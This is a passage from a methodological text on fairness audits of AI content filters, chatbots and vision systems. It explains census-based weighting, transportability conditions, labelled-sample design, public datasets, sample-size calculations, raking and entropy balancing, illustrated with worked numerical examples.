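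Chatbot companies put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before what a user types. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of these prompts to their API queries and, on some tests, also varied the models' settings. Neither change reliably closed the gap between the chatbot and API results. They could match each chatbot only to the closest documented API model, so part of that gap may come from comparing slightly different models. An outside auditor has the same problem. A 3.4-point shift would leave the disparity between two groups unchanged if it affected both equally, but nothing guarantees that it does.

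These tests also left out personalisation, because the researchers turned off memory and chat history and began every prompt in a new window. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that chat products can contain moderation filters and rules that adapt to the user's tone, and that many updates are unannounced. If a system uses an account's history as well as the text, the audit sample must also match the population's mix of histories within each cell. An auditor's new account has only the history of someone who has just joined. Suppose a filter is stricter with accounts it has flagged before. Black authors, whom it wrongly flags more often, would then face stricter treatment over time, and an audit from new accounts would miss this.

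An auditor who can't query the real product at scale may try to build a copy. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how to extract a chatbot's system prompt and run it on the same underlying model, and suggests the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo as a good candidate because its underlying model is public. It also advises auditors to test how closely the copy matches the original. An audit of an untested copy deserves little trust, because circulated system prompts did not reliably reproduce the behaviour of the chatbots that Wang and colleagues tested.

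### Choosing adjustment variables with a diagram

Whether the transport condition holds depends on why the source and the target differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a way to draw these reasons, called a *selection diagram*. The researcher draws an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences, then adds a node S with an arrow to every variable that may arise differently in the two populations. Leaving out an arrow from S is a claim that the variable arises in the same way in both. If the populations differ only in their ages, the diagram for the content filter, within one racial group, is

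S → age → text → flag

The auditor needs to adjust for a set of recorded variables that blocks every path from S to the outcome. Age is enough here because, once it is fixed, nothing that distinguishes the populations can affect the flags. Weighting by age within each race therefore gives the right answer. But if the auditor found the posts by searching for certain slang words, S also has an arrow directly to the text, and neither age nor any other census variable lies on that path. The auditor would then have to adjust for dialect, or whatever else the search affected, and know how common it is in the target population.

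Pearl and Bareinboim worked mainly on applying estimates of medical treatment effects from one population to another, but *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) explains that their approach also applies to purely statistical quantities, such as a classifier's predictions. Several sets of variables may pass the test, as *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) notes, and an auditor can then choose one that has published tables.

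Weighting by a stand-in for the right variable may give the wrong answer. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York. The treatment's effect depends on age, but the researchers recorded only language proficiency, which tends to rise with age. Suppose proficiency scores differ between the cities. If this is only because New Yorkers learn languages earlier, and the cities have the same age mix, the Los Angeles result is already right for New York and weighting would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the result may need adjusting. The recorded data can be the same in both cases, so researchers need outside knowledge to tell which is true. An auditor who has no age data and weights by education instead faces the same uncertainty, since graduates in the sample may be much younger than graduates in the country.

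Adding more variables can also do harm. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, give an example in which a model predicts flu at several sites that measure temperature differently. Both flu and the site's method affect the recorded temperature. Among people with the same high reading, those at a site whose thermometers read too high are less likely to have flu, so comparing people with equal readings creates a difference between the sites. They leave temperature out and use age and exposure to the virus instead.

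### What changes when the rate depends on the true label

A false positive rate describes only harmless posts. Writing Y = 0 for harmless and Y = 1 for toxic, the formula becomes

Σₓ Pₜ(X = x | A = a, Y = 0) · Pₛ(flag | A = a, X = x, Y = 0)

and the false negative rate has the same form, with Y = 1 and missed posts in place of flagged ones. This makes the transport condition less demanding. Only the harmless posts have to be alike in the source and the target, so it does not matter that the auditor made one post in five toxic when the real share may be far lower.

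The weights, however, become harder to find, because they now depend on the age mix of the people who write harmless posts, counted by post, and a census gives the age mix of people. The two were the same in the running example only because every adult wrote one harmless post. Suppose instead that all adults write equally many posts, but 40% of younger people's posts are toxic and 10% of older people's. Under-35s then write 31% of Black authors' harmless posts, although they are 40% of Black adults. The false positive rate is 9.7% for Black authors and 5.0% for White authors, so the gap is 4.7 points instead of 5.1. To make this correction, the auditor needs the toxic share in each cell of the target population. The auditor can't estimate that share from the sample, having decided how many toxic posts to include in it.

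In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study the case where only the frequency of the labels changes. Each group's positive cases look the same in both populations, and so do its negative cases, but the share of positives changes by a different amount in each group. In a selection diagram, S would point only at the true label. They prove that false positive and false negative rates then carry over without weighting. Selection rates generally do not, because they depend on how common positives are, and the share of flags that are correct also changes. In the running example, that share is 57% for Black authors and 71% for White authors. If only one post in fifty were toxic, it would be 10% and 17%.

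In this situation, weighting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Asiaee and Aryan give the example of a hospital where a disease becomes more common in one group between 2019 and 2023. Suppose 10% of healthy people and 80% of sick people have a cough, and a model flags everyone who has one. The false positive rate is then 10% in both years. If the disease spreads from 10% of the group to 40%, the share of the whole group with a cough rises from 17% to 38%. An auditor who weighted the 2019 patients so that 38% had a cough would report a false positive rate of 25%. The mistake is to use the cough rate of all patients where the formula requires the cough rate of healthy ones.

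### Methods that use records from the target population

Researchers often have more than published tables. They may have individual records for many people in the target population, with everything but the true outcome. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows how to use such records when past decisions determined who entered the labelled data. The weights are again target shares divided by sample shares, and a group's false positive rate is the weighted share of its negatives that the system flags. This also corrects the mix of labels, provided that each cell has the same proportion of positives in both populations.

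A case study by Kallus and Zhou comes close to a census-weighted audit. New York's police recorded the people they stopped and frisked, but not the people they did not stop. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on these stops to choose whom to search for weapons, and adjusted it so that it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then weighted the stops to match the city's population by race and police precinct, using the American Community Survey. This showed that the model's apparent fairness had depended on whom the police stopped. In the weighted data, it targeted 11% of innocent White people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of White Hispanic people.

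The precinct table was a cross-tabulation, so this audit had the population figures it needed. Its transport condition is much harder to defend. The model's inputs included 30 possible reasons for suspicion that officers had recorded, and the researchers assumed that these were as common among all residents of a given race and precinct as among those whom the police had stopped. That is hard to believe, since officers stop people because they look suspicious. The weighted figures probably overstate how many innocent residents the model would target, and the differences between groups could be too large or too small.

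Singh and colleagues instead look for conditions under which a fairness gap carries over from the sample to the target without weighting. For false positive and false negative rates, they require the model's inputs to have the same distribution in both populations within each combination of group and true label. The running example does not meet this condition if younger and older people write differently, because under-35s wrote 75% of the Black authors' harmless posts in the sample and only 40% in the target. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can test most of their assumptions without labelled data from the target.

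The newer estimators use target records in two ways. They weight the labelled records, as above, and they also fit a model that predicts the error from a person's characteristics, apply it to every target record and average the predictions. Morrison and colleagues start with this average and add a weighted average of the model's mistakes on the labelled records. Their estimate is *doubly robust*, meaning that with enough data it is correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Ulichney and Coston extend this method to cases where earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone observed, as when a hospital tests only some patients.

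Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model, but both parts of the method rely on the transport condition. Ulichney and Coston state that their version of this condition cannot be tested directly with the data they assume are available. An auditor with only four cells and a full cross-tabulation does not need these models, because both methods reduce to multiplying each cell's error rate by its share and adding the results. Both give an error rate of 10.8% for Black authors. Separate margins do not supply those shares without a further assumption.

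### Comparing two systems on the same posts

Some claims need less than this, as a distinction from drug appraisal shows. *Methods for Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons in Health Technology Appraisal* (Phillippo, Ades and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways for a company to compare drugs from separate trials. If both trials included a placebo group, the company can compare each drug's advantage over placebo, which is an *anchored* comparison. Differences between the trials' patients that affect the drug and the placebo equally then cancel out, so the company has to adjust only for *effect modifiers*, the variables that change the size of a drug's advantage. Without a shared placebo, the comparison is *unanchored*, and the company has to adjust for every variable that affects the patients' outcomes. Phillippo and colleagues say this is widely accepted to be very hard.

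An auditor can get a similar benefit by running two filters on the same posts. In the earlier example, the first filter wrongly flags young Black authors' harmless posts 28% of the time when they are in African American English and 8% of the time otherwise. Suppose a second filter's rates are 22% and 2%. If half of the posts are in the dialect, the filters' overall rates are 18% and 12%. If a fifth are, the overall rates are 12% and 6%. The auditor doesn't know the real mix and so can't state either filter's overall rate, but the first filter's rate is 6 points higher in both cases.

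This works only if dialect affects both filters equally. If the second filter ignored dialect and wrongly flagged 10% of all harmless posts, the difference would be 8 points in the sample and 2 in the country. Dialect would then be an effect modifier, and the auditor would need to know the dialect mix. Whether dialect is an effect modifier also depends on the scale, as Phillippo and colleagues emphasise. In the example with the constant 6-point difference, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5 in the sample and 2 in the country.

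The gap between Black and White authors on a single filter is the difference between two absolute rates. This comparison is unanchored because the two groups write different posts, so errors in the sample cancel only if they affect both groups equally. An auditor can anchor a comparison of two filters' racial gaps, since both filters process the same posts, and that may be enough for a regulator choosing between suppliers. Someone who wants to know how often a filter wrongly flags Black authors needs the absolute rates, and Phillippo and colleagues recommend that anyone who relies on an unanchored comparison also estimate the likely size of the remaining error.

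## Building the labelled sample for language and vision systems

To estimate the content filter's absolute error rates, the auditor needs each record to contain the post, the filter's decision, the human readers' label, and the author's answers about race and age. Each record should also include the date of the query, because companies update their systems without announcing it, and a code identifying the author, because ten posts by one person give the auditor less information than ten posts by ten people.

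The auditor needs true labels to compute error rates but not selection rates. A face matcher needs no separate labelling if the sample has several photographs of each person, since the auditor then knows which pairs match.

The demographic questions should copy the census's wording and answer options so that the categories match. Exact ages are better than age bands because the auditor can group them later to fit whichever census table is available.

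Repairing the categories after the data are collected takes a lot of work. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected conversations with chatbots from 1,500 people around the world and let them describe their ethnicity in their own words, which produced 264 different answers. A language model sorted these into groups, but it turned "American" into "White". Two researchers then checked the answers by hand, agreeing on 94% of them and discussing the rest. To compare their American participants with the census, they still had to merge Hispanic people with "Other", because over 91% of the people in the census's "Other" category are Hispanic. Free text made sense for a worldwide survey, but an auditor matching a sample to one country's census has little reason to use it.

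### Self-reported, perceived and inferred groups

Image datasets differ in who supplies the demographic labels. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) compares several of them. In the first version of Meta's Casual Conversations, participants gave their own age and gender. In Open Images MIAP, annotators recorded the gender and age range they perceived, and UTKFace has labels for "apparent" age, race and gender. *HumaniBench* (2025), a set of questions about news photographs, also uses socially perceived groups and does not treat them as the subjects' own identities.

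Perceived race may be the better variable for testing whether a camera system treats people who *look* Black differently. However, a census records what people say about themselves or their household, so its tables do not give the share of people whom strangers would take to be Black. Annotators also disagree with each other. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, an image dataset built at Sony. The team had three companies annotate the same 70 images, and agreement between them was only 70% on categories that annotators can judge from a picture, such as hair type.

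Auditors who have only names and addresses often infer race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which gets some people's race wrong. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, measured how these errors affect an audit of advertising. In such an audit, the auditor gives the platform a list of people, half Black and half White, and runs two ads to that list at the same time. The skew is the difference between the two ads in the share of viewers who are Black.

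The researchers applied BISG to 100,000 voters in North Carolina, whose records include race. They assigned a race whenever BISG gave it a probability above 0.5. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled White, 14% were Black. Under the researchers' formula, these error rates reduce a true skew of 10 percentage points to an apparent skew of 3.3 points.

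The researchers then simulated ads with known skews. With a list of 10,000 people, the test detected skews between about 4 and 13 points when it used true race but missed them when it used inferred race. Longer lists and a stricter threshold both narrowed this range. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduced the share of White people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, but it also left out more people whose names are weak evidence of their race. Correcting the counts with the known error rates recovered the skews that the uncorrected test had missed. However, the researchers assumed that errors occurred at exactly the expected rates, which real samples will only approximate.

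Errors of this size would also hide most of the gap in the content-filter audit. Suppose that the filter treats people of other races like White authors and that the mislabelled authors are typical of their true group. The unweighted false positive rates of 15% and 7.5% would then appear as 11.2% and 8.6%, and the measured gap would shrink from 7.5 points to 2.6.

Inferring race can also exaggerate a gap. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users by Rieke and colleagues in which inferred race led to both overestimates and underestimates. The danger is greatest when the auditor infers race from something the system reacts to. In the earlier dialect example, an auditor who used African American English to identify Black authors would report a false positive rate of 28% for young Black authors, when the true rate was 18%. An auditor who has to infer race should at least collect self-reports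 from part of the same sample, because the error rates from North Carolina voters may not apply elsewhere.

### What the public samples can be matched to

Few public datasets combine consent with self-reported demographics. FHIBE does so for images, and the second version of Casual Conversations does so for video and speech. Porgali, Albiero and colleagues introduced the latter in *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023), and Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) describes it as mainly for assessing models that are already trained. PRISM is the closest equivalent for chatbots.

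| | FHIBE | Casual Conversations v2 | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 10,318 images | 26,467 videos | 8,011 conversations |
| People | 1,981 | 5,567 | 1,500 |
| Where from | 81 countries and areas | 7 countries | 38 countries |
| Age | Exact, 18 to 75 | Exact | Six bands from 18 up |
| Sex | Pronouns only | Gender | Gender |
| Race or ethnicity | Ancestry by world region | Not recorded | Own words, grouped later |

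An American auditor could match FHIBE to the census margin for age, up to 75, but not to the margins for sex or race. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns because people regard them as less private than sex or gender identity, and for ancestry because racial categories differ between countries. These choices are sensible for a global dataset, but the auditor would have to guess each person's census categories for sex and race. Only 6% of the images, about 620, come from North America.

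FHIBE also has few images per subgroup. Dividing it by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with a median of 9 images each. If a system's true error rate for a group were 10%, it would make no errors on nine independent images 39% of the time.

FHIBE is better suited to finding out why a system fails. On its images, models that detect people did better on people with darker skin, while on FACET, a dataset of images collected without consent, they did better on people with lighter skin. Xiang and colleagues traced their result largely to pose and to how much of the body was visible. For one detector, they found no significant difference by skin tone when most of the body was visible. Census weights for age and sex would probably not have made the two results agree, because census figures contain no information about pose.

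Collecting images with good consent is expensive. The people in FHIBE signed consent forms written to meet European data protection law, and they can withdraw their images later and keep the payment. The team bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, spent about $450,000 on checking, legal services and a data platform, and published 10,318 images, at about $74 each excluding staff salaries.

Casual Conversations v2 could be matched to US margins for age and state, and to the margin for sex if the auditor merges its gender categories. It doesn't record race, so it can't support a census-weighted claim about race. Annotators labelled skin tone on two scales, but US census tables don't include skin tone. Brazil's census asks about "colour or race", but the answers are identities rather than points on a scale. About 8% of the videos come from the United States, so the age and gender margins of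 Brazil or India would be easier to match. However, most participants are under 40 and the median age in India is 25, so a few older people would need large weights.

In the videos, participants either answered one of five questions, such as how they spend their weekends, or read aloud from Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*. A speech recogniser's error rate on readings from a nineteenth-century novel may poorly predict its error rate on phone calls to a bank.

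PRISM comes closest to what a census-weighted audit needs. Kirk and colleagues recruited 386 people in the United States and 341 in Britain through Prolific, a company that finds paid research participants. Prolific matched these samples to simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, but only one variable at a time. An auditor could weight either sample to the same three margins, and also to education or employment. The British census also asks about religion, but the American one does not.

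Matching the census on age within each ethnic group is harder. When the researchers selected participants to fit the cross-tabulation, the American sample shrank to 230 people and the British one to 243, and some groups' shares still differed from the census by about 7 percentage points. They had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to select, so that cell fails the overlap requirement unless the auditor merges it with a neighbouring one. They also left out non-binary participants, for whom the census figures had no category, so an auditor who weights to those figures cannot make claims about non-binary people.

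Newer sets of conversations include the HUMAINE evaluation, whose organisers weighted people's judgements of chatbots to census figures. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) uses PRISM alongside the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants were told to stay anonymous and keep identifying details out of their prompts. This protects the participants but makes their prompts less like those of real users, who often mention where they live or work. Before relying on a newer set, an auditor should check whether it records race and age in the census's categories.

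### Prompts written for pay

Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial. The guided conversations turned to subjects such as abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, while the unguided ones were more often about recipes, travel and popular culture. This mix suited the dataset's purpose, which was to study disagreement, but it differs from the mix of topics in ordinary chatbot use.

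This can distort a gap between groups even when the sample's demographics match the population's exactly. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 18% of Black users' harmless prompts on controversial subjects and 12% of White users', but 3% of everybody's other harmless prompts. The gap is 4 percentage points if two thirds of the harmless prompts are on controversial subjects, but only 0.6 points if a tenth are. An auditor of a general-purpose chatbot should therefore start with PRISM's unguided conversations, even though that discards about two thirds of the data.

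The unguided prompts still come from people who were paid £9 an hour and had to think of something to say to a chatbot. They used laptops or desktop computers, because the task did not work on phones. Some listed paid studies among their uses of chatbots. An auditor can reuse only the opening prompts, because every later message responds to an answer from one of the 21 models of 2023, and the audited system would have answered differently. PRISM's labels for harmful content come from OpenAI's automated moderation tool, so the auditor would still have to hire human readers to establish which prompts are harmless.

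Paid photographs have a similar weakness. People in FHIBE stand closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the picture than people in web images. Xiang and colleagues think this probably helps explain why models did better on FHIBE in many tasks.

An auditor wants prompts that people wrote for their own purposes, along with those people's self-reported demographics. WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, contains such prompts, but its users are anonymous. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), researchers paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their existing ChatGPT histories and report their age, gender and country. But several years of somebody's conversations can identify that person even without a name, so the researchers released only labels such as the topic, purpose and language of each conversation.

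An auditor working in one of the four countries could use those labels to check whether paid prompts have a realistic mix of topics, though nobody can run the labels through a filter. The mix differs between groups. In Nigeria, for example, the share of conversations about health and self-care was 0.5 to 4.5 percentage points higher among women than among men.

### Synthetic personas

Some researchers use *synthetic personas* instead of recruiting people. A synthetic persona is a profile of a fictitious person, usually with a written description and attributes such as age and sex. An auditor could give these profiles to a language model, ask it to write posts in character, and run the posts through the filter. The auditor can create an unlimited number of personas and choose their demographics to fit any census.

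Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, checked how well one such dataset fits. They took a million Korean personas published by the chip company NVIDIA and sorted them into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces. They compared the cells with official figures using the *total variation distance*:

TVD = ½ Σ |q(c) − p(c)|

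Here p(c) is the official share of cell c, q(c) is its share among the personas, and the sum runs over all cells. The result, multiplied by 100, is the largest error, in percentage points, in the share of any subgroup made up of these cells.

The distance was 1.81 points from South Korea's register of residents for April 2026 and 0.56 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The register includes Koreans living abroad, whom the census figures leave out. The register's own distribution also moved by 1.60 points between January 2025 and April 2026 as the population changed. An auditor of any sample, invented or real, should therefore state the date of the official figures and whom they count.

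Raking the personas to the register's separate margins for sex, age and province reduced the distance from 1.81 points to 0.73. Weighting each cell to its official share removed the distance, which was possible because none of the 204 cells was empty. When the researchers used single years of age instead of six age groups, 25 cells were empty.

These demographics are closer to the official figures than PRISM's are, but a language model would still write the posts. Song and Hong stress that matching the demographics does not make the responses valid, and they cite research in which language models made groups look more uniform than they are. This is a serious problem for the content filter. If the model wrote every young Black author's posts in African American English, for example, the transport condition would fail, and even a million personas would give a precise but wrong estimate. Personas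 are useful for testing the auditor's software and finding kinds of text to investigate, but the error rates should come from real people's posts.

### How many records each cell needs

When recruiting real people, the auditor should set a target for each cell, since the rarest cell usually decides whether the sample is adequate. To estimate an error rate p to within d at 95% confidence, a cell needs about

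n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

independent records. For an error rate of 10% and a margin of five points, that is 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.0025, or about 138. Halving the margin would require four times as many.

| Expected error rate | Records for ±5 points | Records for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 203 |
| 10% | 138 | 384 |
| 20% | 246 | 683 |

Only records used to calculate the measure count towards the target. A false positive rate uses only harmless posts, so if one post in five is toxic, the auditor needs about 173 posts to get 138 harmless ones. For a false negative rate, which uses only toxic posts, the auditor would need 690 posts to get 138.

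Several records from one person give less information than the same number from different people. If each person supplies m records and the correlation between errors on the same person's records is ρ, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many records. With six records each and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2, so the cell needs 276 records from 46 people. PRISM has 122 Black participants across all its countries, so even with several conversations each, it could fill only a few cells.

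Estimating the gap between two cells takes more records than estimating either rate alone, because both rates are uncertain. In the running example, the filter wrongly flags 18% of young Black authors' harmless posts and 12% of young White authors'. With 138 posts in each cell, the margin of error on that 6-point gap is 8.4 points, so the auditor could not rule out a gap of zero. Estimating the gap to within five points would take about 389 posts per cell.

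Recruiting by cell takes much less effort than random sampling. Black adults under 35 are 8% of adults in the example country, so a random sample would need about 1,725 authors to include 138 of them. Recruiting 138 authors for each of the four cells requires only 552, and the weights can then restore the correct shares. However, each additional adjustment variable multiplies the number of cells. Splitting these four by sex would double the total to 1,104 authors.

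The auditor also has to hold the recruiting company to the targets. Prolific gives places to other groups if they take too long to fill, which can happen with people over 65. FHIBE's suppliers generally paid more for people who were hard to find, which may have encouraged some to lie about who they were. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, which were more likely to show older people. They then checked a random 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) online. It is safer to ask about race and age before participants can learn which groups are wanted, and to compare their answers with any they gave the recruiting company earlier.

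## Choosing the published tables and computing the weights

Once the records are collected, the auditor needs figures to weight them to. For the residents of a country with a modern census, better figures than separate margins are often available. Many statistical offices also release *microdata*, anonymised records of individual people from which an auditor can build almost any cross-tabulation.

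### Microdata, cross-tabulations and margins

The US Census Bureau surveys a sample of households every year for its American Community Survey and releases records for about 1% of the population. Each record includes a person's age, sex, race, education, income and state. To find what share of Black adults are under 35, the auditor selects the records of Black adults, adds up the survey weights of those under 35, and divides by the group's total weight. Adding sex or education to the table takes one more line of code. The main drawback is that the public file identifies only geographic areas with at least 100,000 people.

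The survey weights matter because some records represent many more people than others. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) used these records to compare models that predict employment. They measured the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people for a model retrained at fixed intervals and for one that was never updated. When every record counted equally, retraining reduced the average gap by 0.69 percentage points. When they weighted the same predictions by the number of people each record represents, retraining increased the gap by 0.53 points.

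| Published figures | What the auditor can learn | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Microdata | Nearly any combination of recorded variables | Build a cross-tabulation, then post-stratify |
| Cross-tabulation | The age mix inside each racial group | Post-stratification |
| Separate margins | The overall age mix and the overall racial mix | Raking or entropy balancing |

Auditors fall back on margins when microdata cover the wrong people or lack an adjustment variable. This happens most often when the audit concerns platform users, since no census records who uses TikTok, but it also happens when the adjustment variable is dialect. In the United States, an auditor who makes a claim about residents and adjusts for age, sex or education should rarely need margins.

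### Errors in the published figures

Survey figures have sampling error. The American Community Survey publishes margins of error at 90% confidence, and dividing these by 1.645 gives the standard errors. The error is negligible for national totals but grows as the auditor splits the table. Suppose a survey of a platform's users reached 30 Black users and found that 30% of them were 35 or over. The standard error of that share is 8.4 points. The content filter's false positive rate is 12 points higher for younger Black authors than for older ones, so an error of that size would move the estimated rate for Black authors by about one point, which is tolerable. A rough cross-tabulation of the platform's users can be more useful than exact marginal totals for a different population.

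Some offices also alter their figures to protect privacy. The Census Bureau added random noise to the counts in most of its 2020 tables. An error of ten people is negligible in a count of 100,000, but it is a quarter of a count of 40. The noise therefore matters for small towns and small groups but hardly affects a national audit.

More ordinary mistakes come from using a table with the wrong date or coverage. The figures should be as close as possible to the date in the audit's claim, and the auditor should read the table's heading to see whom it counts. Many American education tables cover only people aged 25 and over, because younger people may still be studying. Weighting a sample of all adults to match such a table gives graduates too much weight.

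Categories can differ even when their names match. The 2020 US census counted 41.1 million people who gave Black as their only race and 46.9 million who gave it alone or with another race. People who report several races are younger on average, so the choice of definition affects the group's age mix as well as its size. The census also has a separate question about Hispanic origin, so "White" may or may not include Hispanic people. An auditor who asked the census's own questions can reproduce either definition, but other auditors have to merge categories until the audit's match the census's.

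### Post-stratification

With a cross-tabulation, the auditor can compute each cell's weight by dividing its target share by its sample share, as in the running example, a method called *post-stratification*. Using shares of the whole population, instead of shares within each racial group, gives the weighted sample the same cross-tabulation as the population. If the auditor later recruits more people from one cell, the estimate of that cell's error rate becomes more precise, but the cell's share of the total weight doesn't increase.

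A full cross-tabulation can have too many cells for the sample. Two racial groups, six age bands, two sexes and four levels of education make 96 cells, so a sample of 1,000 averages about ten records per cell and probably has none in some. The auditor can merge cells or rake to several smaller cross-tabulations. For an audit of racial gaps, the best tables to rake to are age by race, sex by race and education by race. They fix the distribution of each variable within each racial group, but not how age, sex and education combine within a group.

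### Raking to separate margins

A new invented example shows what raking does when the auditor has no table of age by group. The auditor has run a filter on 1,000 harmless posts, each by a different person.

| Cell | Posts | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, younger | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Group 1, older | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Group 0, younger | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Group 0, older | 400 | 60 | 15% |

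Without weights, the error rate is 15.0% for group 1 and 10.0% for group 0, a gap of 5.0 percentage points. According to official figures, group 1 makes up 30% of the target population and older people make up 50%. Their shares of the sample are 20% and 45%.

Raking corrects one margin at a time. The first step multiplies every record in group 1 by 30/20 = 1.5 and every record in group 0 by 70/80 = 0.875. The groups now have the right sizes, but older people make up only 42.5% of the weighted sample. The second step multiplies older people's weights by 50/42.5 and younger people's by 50/57.5. This corrects the age split but lowers group 1's share to 28.4%. The auditor repeats both steps until the weights stop changing. After the second pass, group 1 is at 29.9%.

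| Share of weighted sample | Start | After group step | After age step | Final | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, younger | 15.0% | 22.5% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 1.37 |
| Group 1, older | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 1.89 |
| Group 0, younger | 40.0% | 35.0% | 30.4% | 29.4% | 0.74 |
| Group 0, older | 40.0% | 35.0% | 41.2% | 40.6% | 1.01 |

In the final column of shares, 9.4 of group 1's 30 points belong to older people, so 31.5% of the group is older. In group 0 it is 57.9%. The error rates become

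- group 1: 0.685 × 10% + 0.315 × 30% = 16.3%
- group 0: 0.421 × 5% + 0.579 × 15% = 10.8%

and the gap is 5.5 points.

The figure of 31.5% came partly from the sample, because the official statistics don't give ages within group 1. Before raking, younger people outnumbered older people three to one in group 1, and the two were equally numerous in group 0, so the ratio of the two odds, or *odds ratio*, was 3. Raking multiplies whole rows and columns of the table by constants, which leaves the odds ratio unchanged. It therefore finds the one table that has the official margins and the sample's odds ratio. Tables with the same margins but a different odds ratio would give different gaps.

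Keeping the sample's odds ratio made sense for Deming and Stephan because they had a sample of the population they were describing. An auditor who lacks such a sample is often better off taking the odds ratio from another source. To audit a platform, the auditor can start with the census table of age by race, rake it to the margins in a survey of users, and post-stratify the posts to the result. This assumes that being young multiplies the odds of joining the platform by the same factor in each racial group. That may be wrong, but it is easier to defend than relying on the odds ratio among whoever happened to enter the sample.

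Raking can also hide a missing cell. If the sample had no older people from group 1, post-stratification would fail with a division by zero. Raking would still match both margins by giving more weight to older people from group 0. The estimated error rate for group 1 would then be 10%, as if all its members were young. The auditor should count the records in every cell before raking.

### Entropy balancing

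Raking works with categories. *Entropy balancing* can also match averages such as mean age, and it starts by stating what makes a set of weights good. Write pᵢ for the share of the total weight that record i receives, and Φ(xᵢ) for the list of characteristics that the auditor wants to match. In Sheng and colleagues' version, the weights minimise

Σᵢ n pᵢ log(n pᵢ)

subject to pᵢ > 0, Σᵢ pᵢ = 1 and Σᵢ pᵢ Φ(xᵢ) = φ*

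where φ* is the list of published averages. The quantity to minimise is zero when all n records count equally and grows as the weights become more uneven. The last constraint makes the weighted sample match the published figures. Setting the derivative to zero, with one multiplier λ for each published average, gives

pᵢ ∝ exp(λᵀΦ(xᵢ))

so each characteristic multiplies a record's weight by a fixed factor. A computer finds the multipliers that satisfy the constraints.

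In the example, Φ has two entries, one for membership of group 1 and one for being older. Their multipliers are 0.62 and 0.32. A younger member of group 0 has a weight of 0.74. Belonging to group 1 multiplies this weight by 1.86 and being older multiplies it by 1.38, so an older member of group 1 has a weight of 1.89. These are exactly the raked weights, because the two procedures have the same solution with equal starting weights and the same margins.

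In *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information*, Chen, Chen and Yu (2022) list the kinds of summary an analyst can match: the share of people in a category, the mean of a continuous variable, or the mean of its square, which fixes the variance when the mean is also matched. They also note that the method gives the same weights as one proposed by Signorovitch and colleagues in 2010, which drug companies use to match a competitor's published trial. Matching a mean is weaker than matching a distribution. A sample of 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds can have an average age of 45 with nobody near that age. A sample in which everyone is under 40 cannot match that average.

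Entropy balancing is also doubly robust. According to Sheng and colleagues, if the transport condition holds, the method requires only that either the outcome or the logarithm of the correct weight be a linear function of the matched characteristics. Josey, Yang and colleagues (2022) call conditions of this sort relatively strong in *A Calibration Approach to Transportability and Data-Fusion with Observational Data*.

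For a fairness audit, the guarantee is also limited because it covers the overall error rate, not the crude gap between groups. Suppose the error rates for younger and older people were 10% and 20% in group 1, and 5% and 15% in group 0. Being older then adds ten points in both groups, so the first, linear model holds. The overall rate in the target population is 5 + 5 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.5 = 11.5%, regardless of the age mix within each group. But the crude gap is 5 points plus 10 times the difference between the groups' shares of older people. It is 5.0 points if half of each group is older and 2.4 points with the raked shares. Under the linear model, raking gives the correct overall rate and within-cell gap, but the crude gap still depends on each group's age mix, which nobody has measured. Raking would give the correct crude gap under the second model, but in this example that model requires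 the population's odds ratio to be 3, as in the sample.

### How precise the weighted gap is

Uneven weights waste information, since a record with a small weight contributes little. The usual summary is the *effective sample size*,

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

which equals n when all weights are equal. For the raked example it is 1,000² / 1,088, or about 919, so weighting costs the auditor the equivalent of 81 records. For the gap it is more useful to calculate the figure for each group. It is 196 out of 200 in group 1 and 780 out of 800 in group 0, so group 1 is still by far the smaller. The weights in the running example are much less even, and there the 400 harmless posts by Black authors are worth only 242.

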